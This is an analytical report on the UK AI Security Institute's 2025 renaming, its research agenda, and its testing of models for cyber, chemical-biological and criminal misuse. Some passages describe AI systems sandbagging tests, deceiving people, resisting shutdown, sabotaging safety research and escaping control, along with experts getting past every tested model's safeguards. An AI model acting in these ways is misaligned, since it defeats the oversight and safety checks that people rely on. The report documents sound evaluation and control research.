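*The AI Security era has begun*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer on the day of the announcement, described the renaming as "a refocus on catastrophic and existential risks". It disagreed with people who thought Britain was turning away from catastrophic risk. According to the article, there was overwhelming pressure when the institute opened in 2023 to treat bias and ethics as part of AI safety. The article argued that this made catastrophic risk harder to deal with, because American Republicans who disliked one part of a package would vote down all of it. In its account, Britain therefore dropped the disputed subjects and renamed the rest "security", hoping this would divide the parties less.

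Transformer called the change mainly an attempt to win favour with Trump. It agreed with Meyer about the government's motive but disagreed about what would survive. In support it quoted Hogarth, who said the institute continued to take seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems". Transformer also called bias and ethics very important, but thought them politically hopeless in the near future, with the possible exception of AI's effect on jobs.

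Ó hÉigeartaigh set out a similar strategy without discussing the renaming. He thought the next summit should not combine extreme risks with diversity, inclusion and social harms, because the result would be confused and each cause would get less than it needed. He argued that extreme risks called for separate talks among technical and security experts, which would threaten Vance's programme less because they concerned only the most advanced models and did not require society-wide rules. Any international cooperation needed American support, he argued, and a narrower focus should make that easier to win.

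Other people in AI safety were less confident. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, cared less about the institute's name than about whether its work continued. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes him saying that safety and security "go hand in hand".

The Center for AI Policy, an American group worried about the gravest risks, feared that the renaming meant a real loss. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), it argued that the new focus covers only harms with a clear perpetrator, such as a terrorist or a fraudster, and would miss an AI system that fails by itself while running a power grid or trading in financial markets. The group compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe, and noted that AI systems had already deceived people strategically and resisted being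 shut down.

Meyer also thought the institute no longer seemed concerned with AI "running amok", but he published his article the evening before Kyle spoke. Kyle's speech contradicts both accounts as descriptions of government policy, though it could not show how many people the institute would assign to the problem.

MacCarthy and Transformer both approved of the renaming, but for opposite reasons. MacCarthy considered existential risk a distraction and hoped that governments would now push it aside for good. The two expected the renaming to have opposite effects on research, so at least one of them was mistaken.

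Later evidence about public language does not decide between these readings. *Position* (2026), a paper on what tests of AI behaviour can prove, places the renaming in a wider shift. The American institute also dropped "Safety" from its name in 2025, and the summits went from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. The paper acknowledges that each change had its own cause, but sees them all as part of a move away from checking for catastrophic risk before release as the main public theme. But if Transformer was right that the new name was supposed to let the work continue with less attention, we would also expect less public talk of catastrophe.

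Geoffrey Irving's *Reflections on AISI* gives Transformer's view some support. He describes dividing his time as chief scientist among most of the institute's research teams "with a focus on catastrophic risk". However, this is only how one senior person spent his time, and he had joined because of such risks long before the renaming.

### Where the readings part

The three readings overlap more than the arguments of February 2025 suggest. Everyone expected more work on crime and national security, so the new criminal misuse team does not favour any one reading. Critics and Transformer also agreed that the institute would no longer focus on bias. The readings differ on what happened to the rest of the institute's work, and evidence can settle most of these differences.

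One question is whether misuse testing grew at the expense of other work. The institute's staff was increasing, so growth alone would prove little, and critics need to show that other teams lost people or money, or published less. A second question is whether alignment research shrank, which should be visible in the institute's spending, hiring and publications.

Team names are a poor guide to whether societal research changed. "Societal resilience" might cover the same studies as "societal impacts" or different ones, so any comparison has to look at what researchers studied before and after February 2025.

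Independence is the hardest to measure. One sign would be that the institute still published findings that embarrassed AI companies, as it did in May 2024. Kyle repeated one such finding in Munich, that users could get around the safeguards of every model the institute had tested. But he also said that when the institute tested models from other countries, the government would share the results with allies and could not discuss them publicly, so the institute could tell the public less and still be independent of companies.

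None of these commentators drew up a list of predictions, but their arguments imply the following.

| Question | Ministers: the same work under a fitting name | Critics: a retreat from public harms | Transformer: political cover for catastrophic-risk work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did misuse testing grow at the expense of other work? | No. It grows and other work continues. | Yes. Weapons, cyberattacks and crime displace social harms. | Only at the expense of bias and ethics. |
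| Did alignment research shrink? | No. It stays about the same. | Yes, for the Center for AI Policy. Birtwistle and Khlaaf made no prediction. | No. It holds steady or grows. |
| Was societal research cut? | No. Bias was never central, and other subjects continue. | Yes. The cuts go beyond bias to inequality and other social effects. | Yes for bias and ethics, though perhaps not for jobs. |
| Did the institute become less independent? | No. Its relations with companies stay the same. | Yes. It moves closer to defence and industry and tests less strictly. | No. Its public language changes but its findings do not. |

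Changes in the amount of alignment work the institute does would best distinguish the readings. A clear decline would count against the ministers' and Transformer's readings, while strong growth would refute the Center for AI Policy's and disappoint MacCarthy. Growth would not answer Birtwistle's complaint, since an institute can expand its work on alignment and still abandon its work on discrimination.

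Growth in alignment research would also not prove that the new name protected it. The institute might have planned the expansion before February 2025, or expanded in response to faster progress in AI. Transformer's claim about political cover needs further evidence that British ministers or American officials tolerated research described as security work that they would have opposed if it had been described as safety work.

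## What the 2025 research agenda contains and how it differs from the 2023 plan

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its research agenda on 6 May 2025, less than three months after changing its name. In a statement quoted in techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), Peter Kyle said the agenda explained "for the first time" how the institute's work protected national security. The agenda is a better guide than his February speech to what the renamed institute meant to study, because it describes teams, methods and planned experiments.

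AISI's *Our Research Agenda* sets out the institute's priorities at the time of publication. AISI also wanted it to encourage other research bodies to take up the same problems, funders to support them and potential collaborators to get in touch. For nearly every line of research, it describes the problem, the team's methods and future objectives. It gives no budgets, staff numbers or deadlines.

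### How the institute chooses what to study

AISI names three main considerations:

- whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security
- whether the most advanced AI makes the risk particularly worse
- whether a research organisation backed by the government is best placed to deliver the remedy.

These tests are loose because AISI introduces them as factors it draws on, sets no threshold for severity and doesn't explain what happens when a risk meets one test and fails another. It also expects the list of risks to change with advice from government, society and the national security community. In February 2024 the institute used a more cautious standard. According to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), it was starting with risks that were both significant and plausible, and that its staff or partners had the skills to test. The 2025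 tests don't mention plausibility, which leaves more room for dangers that nobody has yet observed.

AISI has no power to compel companies, so it also describes three "routes to impact" for its research. The first, "state awareness", is telling decision-makers in the British government, the US government and allied states what frontier AI can do. The second, "international protocols", is turning findings into standards and trying to get developers and other countries to follow them. The third, acting as an "independent technical partner to labs", is testing companies' models and telling the companies about dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

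### Eleven lines of research

About half of the agenda is about six kinds of risk, which AISI calls domains.

Cyber misuse covers people using AI to attack computer systems. By May 2025 the team had built more than 80 automated tests, and also asked cybersecurity experts to push models as far as they could. Dual-use science concerns AI that is highly capable at scientific tasks, which can help both honest researchers and people with harmful aims. Criminal misuse covers a wider range of offences, such as embezzlement and scams that use a faked voice. The institute studies these offences with the Home Office and law enforcement.

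The autonomous systems team asks whether an AI system could escape human control and whether it would tend to try. It borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, including fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the failures that could cause it. One of its main worries is "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a test than it could, hiding a dangerous ability.

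Societal resilience covers risks that arise as AI spreads, even when nobody misuses it, such as overreliance on AI, market instability caused by many AI agents interacting, and changes in the labour market. Human influence covers persuasion and deception, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and subtle steering of users for commercial or political ends.

Two strands support all six domains. In the first, science of evaluations, researchers check whether the tests run by the institute and others justify the conclusions people draw from them. The second, which the institute calls capabilities post-training, is its elicitation work. Researchers give a model better instructions, extra tools or further training, because a quick test may understate what a determined user could achieve.

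The last three strands are about solutions. Safeguards researchers attack the defences that companies put around their models and look for better ones. Control researchers assume that a model might work against its operators, and design monitoring and restrictions that should still work if it does. Alignment researchers aim to build systems that don't attempt to cause harm.

The alignment team starts with honesty, because a dishonest system could hide the evidence that it is dangerous. It hopes to find what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that some claim about the system must be true if a process such as training has converged (roughly, settled on a stable result). Such a proof would not show that a real training run had converged, so the team also plans experiments to test that assumption.

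Loss of control is a main concern of three of the eleven strands: autonomous systems, control and alignment. AISI wrote that it wanted methods that would still work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. These plans are hard to reconcile with the Center for AI Policy's fear that the institute would study only harms for which a person was to blame.

### What the agenda leaves out

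The institute names dual-use science as a domain but declines, in a footnote, to give details. It explains more generally that it "cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives" because its work is sensitive.

This secrecy began before the change of name. In February 2024 AISI kept its test methods confidential to prevent anyone from using them to manipulate results, and said it would publish only "a select portion" of its findings. But it did report that it had tested a series of language models on 101 microbiology questions, and that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The 2025 agenda has no comparable detail, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether work on biological and chemical weapons was growing and displacing work on other subjects.

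The agenda also does not mention bias, discrimination or privacy, and it gives no reason. Judging by the selection tests, the reason may be that bias can cause widespread harm but it is less clear that the most advanced models make it worse. When the institute repeated an outside study of stereotypes in AI-generated images for its February 2024 account, it found that the stereotypes had persisted in newer models, but did not find that they had grown.

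The same reasoning would count against a subject that the agenda does include. AISI was exploring ways to combat AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, including those made with open-source models. The harm is very severe, but offenders don't need the most advanced AI to cause it. The tests alone therefore don't explain why the agenda includes this subject but not bias. A better explanation is probably that ministers had asked for work on child sexual abuse in February 2025 and had publicly ruled out work on bias.

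### A worked example: can AI turn a novice into an attacker?

One planned experiment shows how the tests work when a topic fits them well. AISI wanted to know whether AI lets people with little skill carry out cyberattacks that would otherwise be beyond them. It proposed to give a set of cyber tasks to two groups of such people, one with AI models and the other with only the internet.

Uplift is the difference in success rate between the group with AI and the group without it. If 30 of 100 people complete a task with AI and 20 of 100 complete it without AI, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The group without AI is essential because some novices would have succeeded with a search engine alone.

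Before the Bletchley summit, the institute worked with Trail of Bits, whose experts judged how well language models did on each stage of a cyberattack. AISI acknowledged that this early work had no baseline of people working without a model for comparison, and concluded only that AI might help novices with a limited number of tasks.

The topic easily meets the severity criterion, because a large increase in the number of people who can attack a hospital or a power company could be a national emergency. The experiment would measure whether advanced AI makes that risk worse. There was already some reason to expect an effect, since the institute had found in 2023 that models could sometimes coach a user through a problem in a way that web search could not. But the models were also often wrong, and so might leave a novice worse off.

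The case for government involvement needs more argument, because the third test refers to remedies and this experiment is a measurement. But AISI describes its domains more broadly as risks "which governments have a role in addressing". Government researchers can consult the National Cyber Security Centre about how real attackers work, and they have no product to sell. The UK government made both points in 2023, when it argued that only governments could run tests that need very sensitive knowledge and that outside evaluations should be free of commercial pressure.

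The results could then have an impact through all three routes. Officials would learn how many more attackers to expect, companies would learn which kinds of help to block, and other countries could repeat the method.

### The 2023 plan and the 2025 agenda compared

The founding plan of November 2023 was broader and vaguer than the 2025 agenda. The UK government wanted the institute to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The plan listed four priorities for testing: dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control. It also suggested research projects, such as better ways of testing models and tools that would let more people influence how companies develop AI.

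By February 2024 the institute had turned this into a working programme on misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. The table compares these two documents with the 2025 agenda, and its last column describes how the agenda differs from the 2023 plan.

| Theme | November 2023 plan | February 2024 account | May 2025 agenda | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Part of dual-use capabilities | Misuse workstream | Separate domain, with research on defence | Widened |
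| Chemical and biological misuse | Part of dual-use capabilities | Misuse workstream | Dual-use science, details withheld | Renamed |
| Crime other than cybercrime | Not a separate topic | Not a separate topic | Criminal misuse | New |
| Loss of control | Deception, self-copying, resistance to intervention | Autonomous systems | Autonomous systems, including sandbagging and models' tendencies | Widened |
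| AI that builds stronger AI | Possible subject for tests | Planned subject for tests | No separate item | Absent |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Part of two priorities | Part of two workstreams | Human influence, including emotional bonds | Widened |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of societal impacts | Experiments published | Not mentioned | Absent |
| Privacy | Part of societal impacts | Not a topic | Not mentioned | Absent |
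| Democracy and trust in institutions | Part of societal impacts | Not named | Covered only indirectly | Absent by name |
| Effects of AI's spread through society | Proposed research | Study of how people use AI | Societal resilience | Widened |
| Safeguards | Safety and security tests | Separate workstream | Separate strand, including open-weight models | Widened |
| Science of evaluations | Proposed research | Supporting research | Separate strand | Kept |
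| Elicitation | Proposed research | Planned research | Capabilities post-training | Renamed |
| Control | Not named | Demonstration by a partner | Separate strand | New |
| Alignment | Not named | Planned research | Separate strand | New |
| Tools for public influence over AI | Proposed research | Not named | Not mentioned | Absent |

The table supports Kyle's claim of continuity for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for bias. AISI had studied bias earlier, publishing its own experiment in February 2024 on whether a chatbot's career advice depended on a teenager's sex and social class.

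The table does not show when the emphasis moved away from bias, but it had happened by October 2024, four months before the institute was renamed. By then, the institute's examples of its work on societal impacts were whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether AI gives safe advice. These were only examples, so work on bias may have continued, but the critics who blamed the new name were probably objecting to a shift that had begun earlier.

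Work on control and alignment also began before February 2025. The institute had planned alignment research a year earlier, around the time it hired Geoffrey Irving. In March 2025, the institute wrote in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that it had spent the past year building tests and would now scale up research on reducing the risks. The post described the same three solution strands that appeared in the agenda two months later.

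AISI called societal resilience "a new research activity for 2025", which is true of the team's programme but less so of the idea. In 2023 the UK government had already proposed to measure the "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects of integrating AI into society" and to collect data on how people use AI. In October 2024 the institute opened a grant programme for research on such risks.

The intended audience also changed. In 2023 the UK government wanted the institute to share information with the public too, and suggested a process for people to report harm from AI systems. None of the three routes to impact in the 2025 agenda is aimed at the public.

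The most surprising omission from the 2025 agenda is AI that helps to build stronger AI. Both earlier documents named it as something to test, and in August 2024 the institute published interviews with AI researchers on the subject, which it had paid the research group Epoch AI to conduct. The 2025 agenda covers only related problems, such as an AI system that sabotages safety research. The institute has since returned to the subject. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (2026), the prime minister read out part of the institute's letter of November 2026. That part warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this was speeding up development.

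### What the institute published before and after the renaming

The agenda sets out intentions, and the institute's blog offers a rough check on what happened next. AISI gives most posts a date and a category but publishes no totals, so the figures below come from a manual count. They cover two periods, from 7 September 2023 to 13 February 2025 and from 14 February 2025 to 30 November 2026.

| Category | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
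|---|---:|---:|
| Organisation | 21 | 21 |
| Red Team | 1 | 12 |
| Science of Evaluations | 2 | 6 |
| Engineering | 0 | 6 |
| Cyber & Autonomous Systems | 1 | 5 |
| Human Influence | 1 | 4 |
| Control | 0 | 4 |
| Societal Resilience | 0 | 4 |
| Safety Cases | 3 | 0 |
| Chem-Bio | 0 | 2 |
| Model Transparency | 0 | 2 |
| Strategic Awareness, Analysis | 0 | 2 |
| No label, mostly on cyber or measurement | 0 | 8 |
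| Total | 29 | 76 |

The rate of publication roughly doubled, from 1.7 posts a month to 3.5 in the second period, which is about four months longer. The share of "Organisation" posts fell from 72% to 28%. At first sight, the institute had moved from writing mostly about itself to writing about its research.

The labels partly create that impression. The early "Organisation" posts include some of the institute's main test results, such as its evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institute has also changed its labels, and the web address for its safeguards category now leads to posts labelled "Red Team". Half of the 12 Red Team posts since the renaming are about how models misbehave rather than how people misuse them. Two of the four posts on societal resilience are about crime.

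The institute's blog has no category for alignment, so anyone who relied on its categories would conclude that the institute did no alignment research. The institute files announcements of its alignment grants under "Organisation", and its alignment team published its own, more detailed agenda on an outside forum the day after the main agenda came out.

Secrecy distorts the count even more. The first posts labelled "Chem-Bio" appeared on 26 October 2026, although the institute had been testing models for chemical and biological dangers since its first year. It had evaluated 16 models by November 2024, far more than it had reported on publicly. Counting posts also measures effort poorly, since a partnership announcement counts as much as an experiment that took a year. The count is reasonable evidence that the institute became more open about its technical work, but it can't show how it divided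 its staff or money.

### Whether the agenda is still in force

The 2025 research agenda was still current at the end of November 2026. That month, AISI's *About* page and the page carrying the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell both still linked to it as the institute's "most recent research agenda". The institute has published later documents on single parts of its research, including *Our priority research areas*, which describes for applicants what the Alignment Project will fund.

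The link on the About page is weak evidence that researchers still follow the agenda, because the same page still described the institute as part of DSIT four months after the prime minister had broken up that department. Job listings are better evidence. In October 2026, AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* still grouped several teams under "Risks" and "Solutions", as the agenda does, but some of the teams had changed. Cyber and autonomous systems had become one team, and dual-use science was recruiting as "Chem/Bio". The About page also listed AI systems that conduct their own AI research among its examples of what the institute studies, a subject that was in the 2023 plan but not in the agenda.

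## Testing for misuse: what was kept and what was added

The institute has done more work on weapons, cyberattacks and crime since it was renamed in February 2025, as all sides expected. It has tested many more models, set them harder tasks and published more of the results. But most of this testing began before the renaming, and the main new subject is crime beyond cyberattacks.

### How a threat becomes a test

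The method is clearest in the cyber work. AISI first works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and other security specialists to develop scenarios in which AI could cause serious harm, such as an attack on critical national infrastructure. Researchers then list the abilities a model would need for each scenario, such as finding software flaws, gathering intelligence about a target or writing malicious code. They also estimate how much skill a person would need to get that help from the model.

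Next they write tasks that a computer can mark. Many are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to reach hidden text. The institute ranks tasks by the experience a human would need. The easiest suit a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst. The higher levels suit apprentices with one to three years in cybersecurity, practitioners with three to ten, and experts with at least ten.

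Researchers can run automated tasks quickly before a model's release, but the institute found that these tasks often fail to show the model's full ability. So teams of cyber and AI specialists also work with the model directly to find the most it can do and the least human help it needs to finish a task.

Finally, to measure uplift, researchers compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

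### The first published round

The AI Security Institute's May 2024 progress report lists four areas that the institute had tested in April, ten months before it was renamed: cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. The first three are the core of its misuse testing today.

In that exercise AISI tested five publicly available language models, which it identified by colour instead of name. It set them 83 capture-the-flag challenges meant for high-school students, 12 meant for university students, and 10 private ones written by its own experts. AISI used the private challenges to check for memorisation, because the public ones might have been in the models' training data. The best models solved more than half of the school challenges but few of the university ones, and did about as well on the private set.

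The institute also asked the models and experts with doctorates or similar experience more than 600 chemistry and biology questions. The experts could search the web and spend up to an hour on each answer. Most models performed about as well as the experts. The comparison was rough, since only two experts answered each basic biology question. The grading software also agreed with human graders less closely than the humans agreed with one another, and the disagreements were mostly over which answers were partly right.

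### Two years of cyber results

The institute published its first overall account of its findings, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report covers more than 30 systems that the institute had tested since November 2023. It does not name models or companies, because the institute wanted to show the direction of progress rather than rank developers. Researchers normally ran each task ten times per model and reported the average.

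The best models succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023, just over 10% in early 2024, and about 50% by late 2025. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task. It estimated that in early 2023 models could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a human expert under ten minutes, and that by mid-2025 they could do the same with tasks that would take an expert over an hour. The length of task they could complete half the time had doubled roughly every eight months.

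Models still struggled with complete attacks. The institute had begun to use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into in a long series of steps. It published results for the first three stages of one nine-stage range. Models were getting better at the easiest stage but seldom completed the other two.

These figures probably understate what models could do. When researchers spent two weeks improving one leading model's tools and instructions, its success rate on a set of practice tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

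### Complete attacks in 2026

The weakness in long attacks lasted only a few more months. In April 2026 the institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, about a model Anthropic had just announced. According to the evaluation, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025.

It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control technology. However, it got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems, so the failure did not show how well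 it could attack industrial equipment.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched the result on The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported the institute's view that hacking skills were increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision. If so, a company can't prevent its models from becoming good at hacking just by not training them for it.

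By May the institute had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. The institute revised its estimate of the pace in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, using a stricter measure than before, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was 16 minutes of expert work. In November 2025 the institute had put the doubling time at eight months on this measure too, but by February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The change raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to nearly sixfold.

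Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, but the institute could not tell by how much because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them. The institute had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The faster trend did not depend on any one model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single result was left out. Data on software tasks from METR, the nonprofit that devised the method, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

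Some people doubted that the jump mattered much. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* records their argument that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview on a range of tests, yet its launch had caused no catastrophe. This is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but a weaker one to the institute's findings, which concerned small, poorly defended networks that the attacker had already entered. The test networks had no security staff, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute wrote that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

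The institute then built harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. It had paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident it reported in August, but on 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluations could resume.

On 1 December the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The designers of The Last Ones had planted a route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy's designers modelled the likely threats and had the network's security design reviewed, but planted no route, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The range therefore tests whether a model can find an attack that nobody prepared for it.

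AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before a technical fault stopped its last run, and the control, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

| Model | Results published | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
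|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | The Last Ones | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
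| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also notes that a setup mistake gave the model a head start and that the network again had no defenders watching it. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures suggest that the mistake alone does not explain GPT-6.2 Astra's success. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so public users of GPT-6.2 Astra would not have the same tool.

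The government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded at once, telling all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that frontier AI had changed the risks they face. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported the NCSC's advice that they should reassess their resilience immediately. The institute's measurement led directly to official advice, a clear case of what the research agenda calls "state awareness".

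### Chemistry and biology

The institute publishes less about chemical and biological misuse and withholds the details of its highest-risk tests. Most of what it has made public on the subject is in the Trends Report.

AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one for chemistry and one for biology. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best model led them by about 60%. If that is a relative lead, the model would have scored roughly 61%.

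Laboratory work takes more than knowing the answers, so the institute also asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Graders scored these out of ten, and a score below five meant that something essential was missing. Models began to produce workable protocols in late 2024, and the institute confirmed in a laboratory that some of them worked. Every frontier model it tested in late 2025 also gave better advice than human experts on why an experiment had gone wrong. In mid-2025, models overtook the experts at answering such questions from photographs, which matters because a novice may not know how to describe the problem.

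Models were less reliable at combining the steps of a design. In one test, they could find the genetic sequences needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to complete the design.

The most direct evidence of uplift comes from a study in which people without scientific training wrote protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher for those with a frontier model than for those with only the internet, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are successes divided by failures, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. The Trends Report gives no success rates for the two groups, but if 20 of 100 people in the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or 54 successes in 100, and the margin of error gives a range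 of about 41 to 66. The real difference in percentage points could be larger or smaller than in this example.

Someone with a feasible plan must still carry out the experiment. The institute wrote that in its internal studies, novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This may be because the model helped them, or because more determined people both used the model more and worked harder in the laboratory. The institute said it hoped to publish more of these results.

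On 26 October 2026 AISI published two studies of specialised AI tools for biology. Unlike chatbots, these tools work directly with biological data such as proteins. Both studies examined ways to keep dangerous abilities from people who might misuse them. In the first, AISI tested whether leading AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. Some developers let only approved people use such tools, but this protects much less if anyone can ask an agent to make a copy.

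The other study tested a safeguard for protein models that anyone can download, in which developers remove hazardous material from the training data. AISI found that this weakened the targeted ability without much damage to others. However, the protection did not necessarily survive further training, and anyone who has downloaded a model can train it further.

These studies show a widening of the biological work, from what models know to how well particular controls would hold.

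### How well safeguards hold

The institute has tested safeguards since before the renaming, and its findings have never been reassuring. In the 2024 exercise, AISI tried to get past the safeguards of four of the five models. All four answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. Their answers to similar harmless questions stayed about as accurate as before, so getting past the safeguards probably didn't make the harmful answers much worse either.

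By late 2025 some companies had much stronger safeguards. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts took ten minutes to find a way past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. The institute expected a novice to take far longer.

Two systems are too few to prove a trend, and AISI was careful not to claim that all safeguards were improving. It had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and each method worked across many kinds of harmful request. Companies had put most of their effort into preventing biological misuse, so other kinds of misuse were usually easier. Basic methods still worked on some recent systems. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that worked even on the best-defended systems.

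More capable models were not reliably safer. When the institute compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack, differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. The amount of work the developer had put into defences mattered more. This matters for policy because safeguards will not improve by themselves as models do.

### The gap between open and closed models

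Even good safeguards on the leading models only delay misuse. Most of those models are closed, so people can use them only through a service the developer controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. The institute therefore measures how long open models take to catch up with the leading ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the gap at four to seven months. Internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months. The institute used 70 cyber tasks across its four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months before it. On the ranges, GLM-5.2 was closer to a model released nearly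 seven months before it. The institute gave the ranges less weight because it had only a few of them.

Safeguards did little to hinder these tests, and the open models were also cheap. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with the comparable Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. For the price of one attempt with a Claude model, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyber.

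Later that month the institute and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model as a service and was about to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a separate set of 41 tasks, it never produced the most serious kind of software attack, while those American models did so in about 20.

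Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after the institute reported the first success by any model. Its average progress was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. Both comparisons suggest that defenders have only months between learning what a leading model can do and facing a similarly capable one without safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests.

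### Fraud and child abuse images

The criminal misuse team is the clearest addition from February 2025. It works with the Home Office, national security officials and the police to describe how criminals might use AI against people in Britain, and looks for cases where a model would help criminals much more than the internet or the dark web already does.

In its research agenda, AISI described one of its early tests. Staff and government partners wrote requests for technical help with crimes. Some were plainly harmful, such as a request for ways to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing, while others could have had an innocent purpose. They reworded these requests to make a large set and gave them to several models. Another model then sorted each reply into a refusal, an answer of little substance or a substantial answer. The institute reports gaps in refusals to developers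 so that they can train their models to refuse more consistently.

This method measures whether a model complies with a request, but its answer might still be useless to a criminal. The early tests also used only single text questions, whereas a fraudster might hold a long conversation or fake a relative's voice. The institute planned to compare models with ordinary internet search and to add sound, images and video to the tests.

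AISI has since moved some way in that direction. In early 2026 it published a framework for measuring how far text-based models can help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. In February it began a partnership with the voice AI company ElevenLabs to study the security and social effects of artificial voices.

In December 2025 the institute also set out its approach to AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It works with other parts of government and outside experts to prevent people from making and spreading such images. Open models make this harder, because a company that trains its chatbot to refuse can't stop somebody from running an open model at home.

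### What the growth means for the three readings

Misuse testing grew, as expected under all three readings. The institute reported on five models in May 2024 and on more than 30 by the end of 2025. In 2024 it relied mainly on challenges written for students, but by July 2026 it had 96 cyber tasks and several ranges of its own. These figures somewhat overstate the growth, because the institute left much of its earlier testing unpublished.

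The ministers' reading fits this part of the work best. The institute was testing for cyber, chemical and biological misuse and probing safeguards before it had "Security" in its name. It would also have needed harder tests if it had still been called "Safety", because models kept becoming too capable for the existing ones. In 2024 models struggled with university challenges, and by the end of 2026 they could break into a network whose designers had tried to make it secure. Kyle's claim that the work "won't change" was still too strong, because the criminal misuse team took on crimes that the institute had not previously treated as a separate subject.

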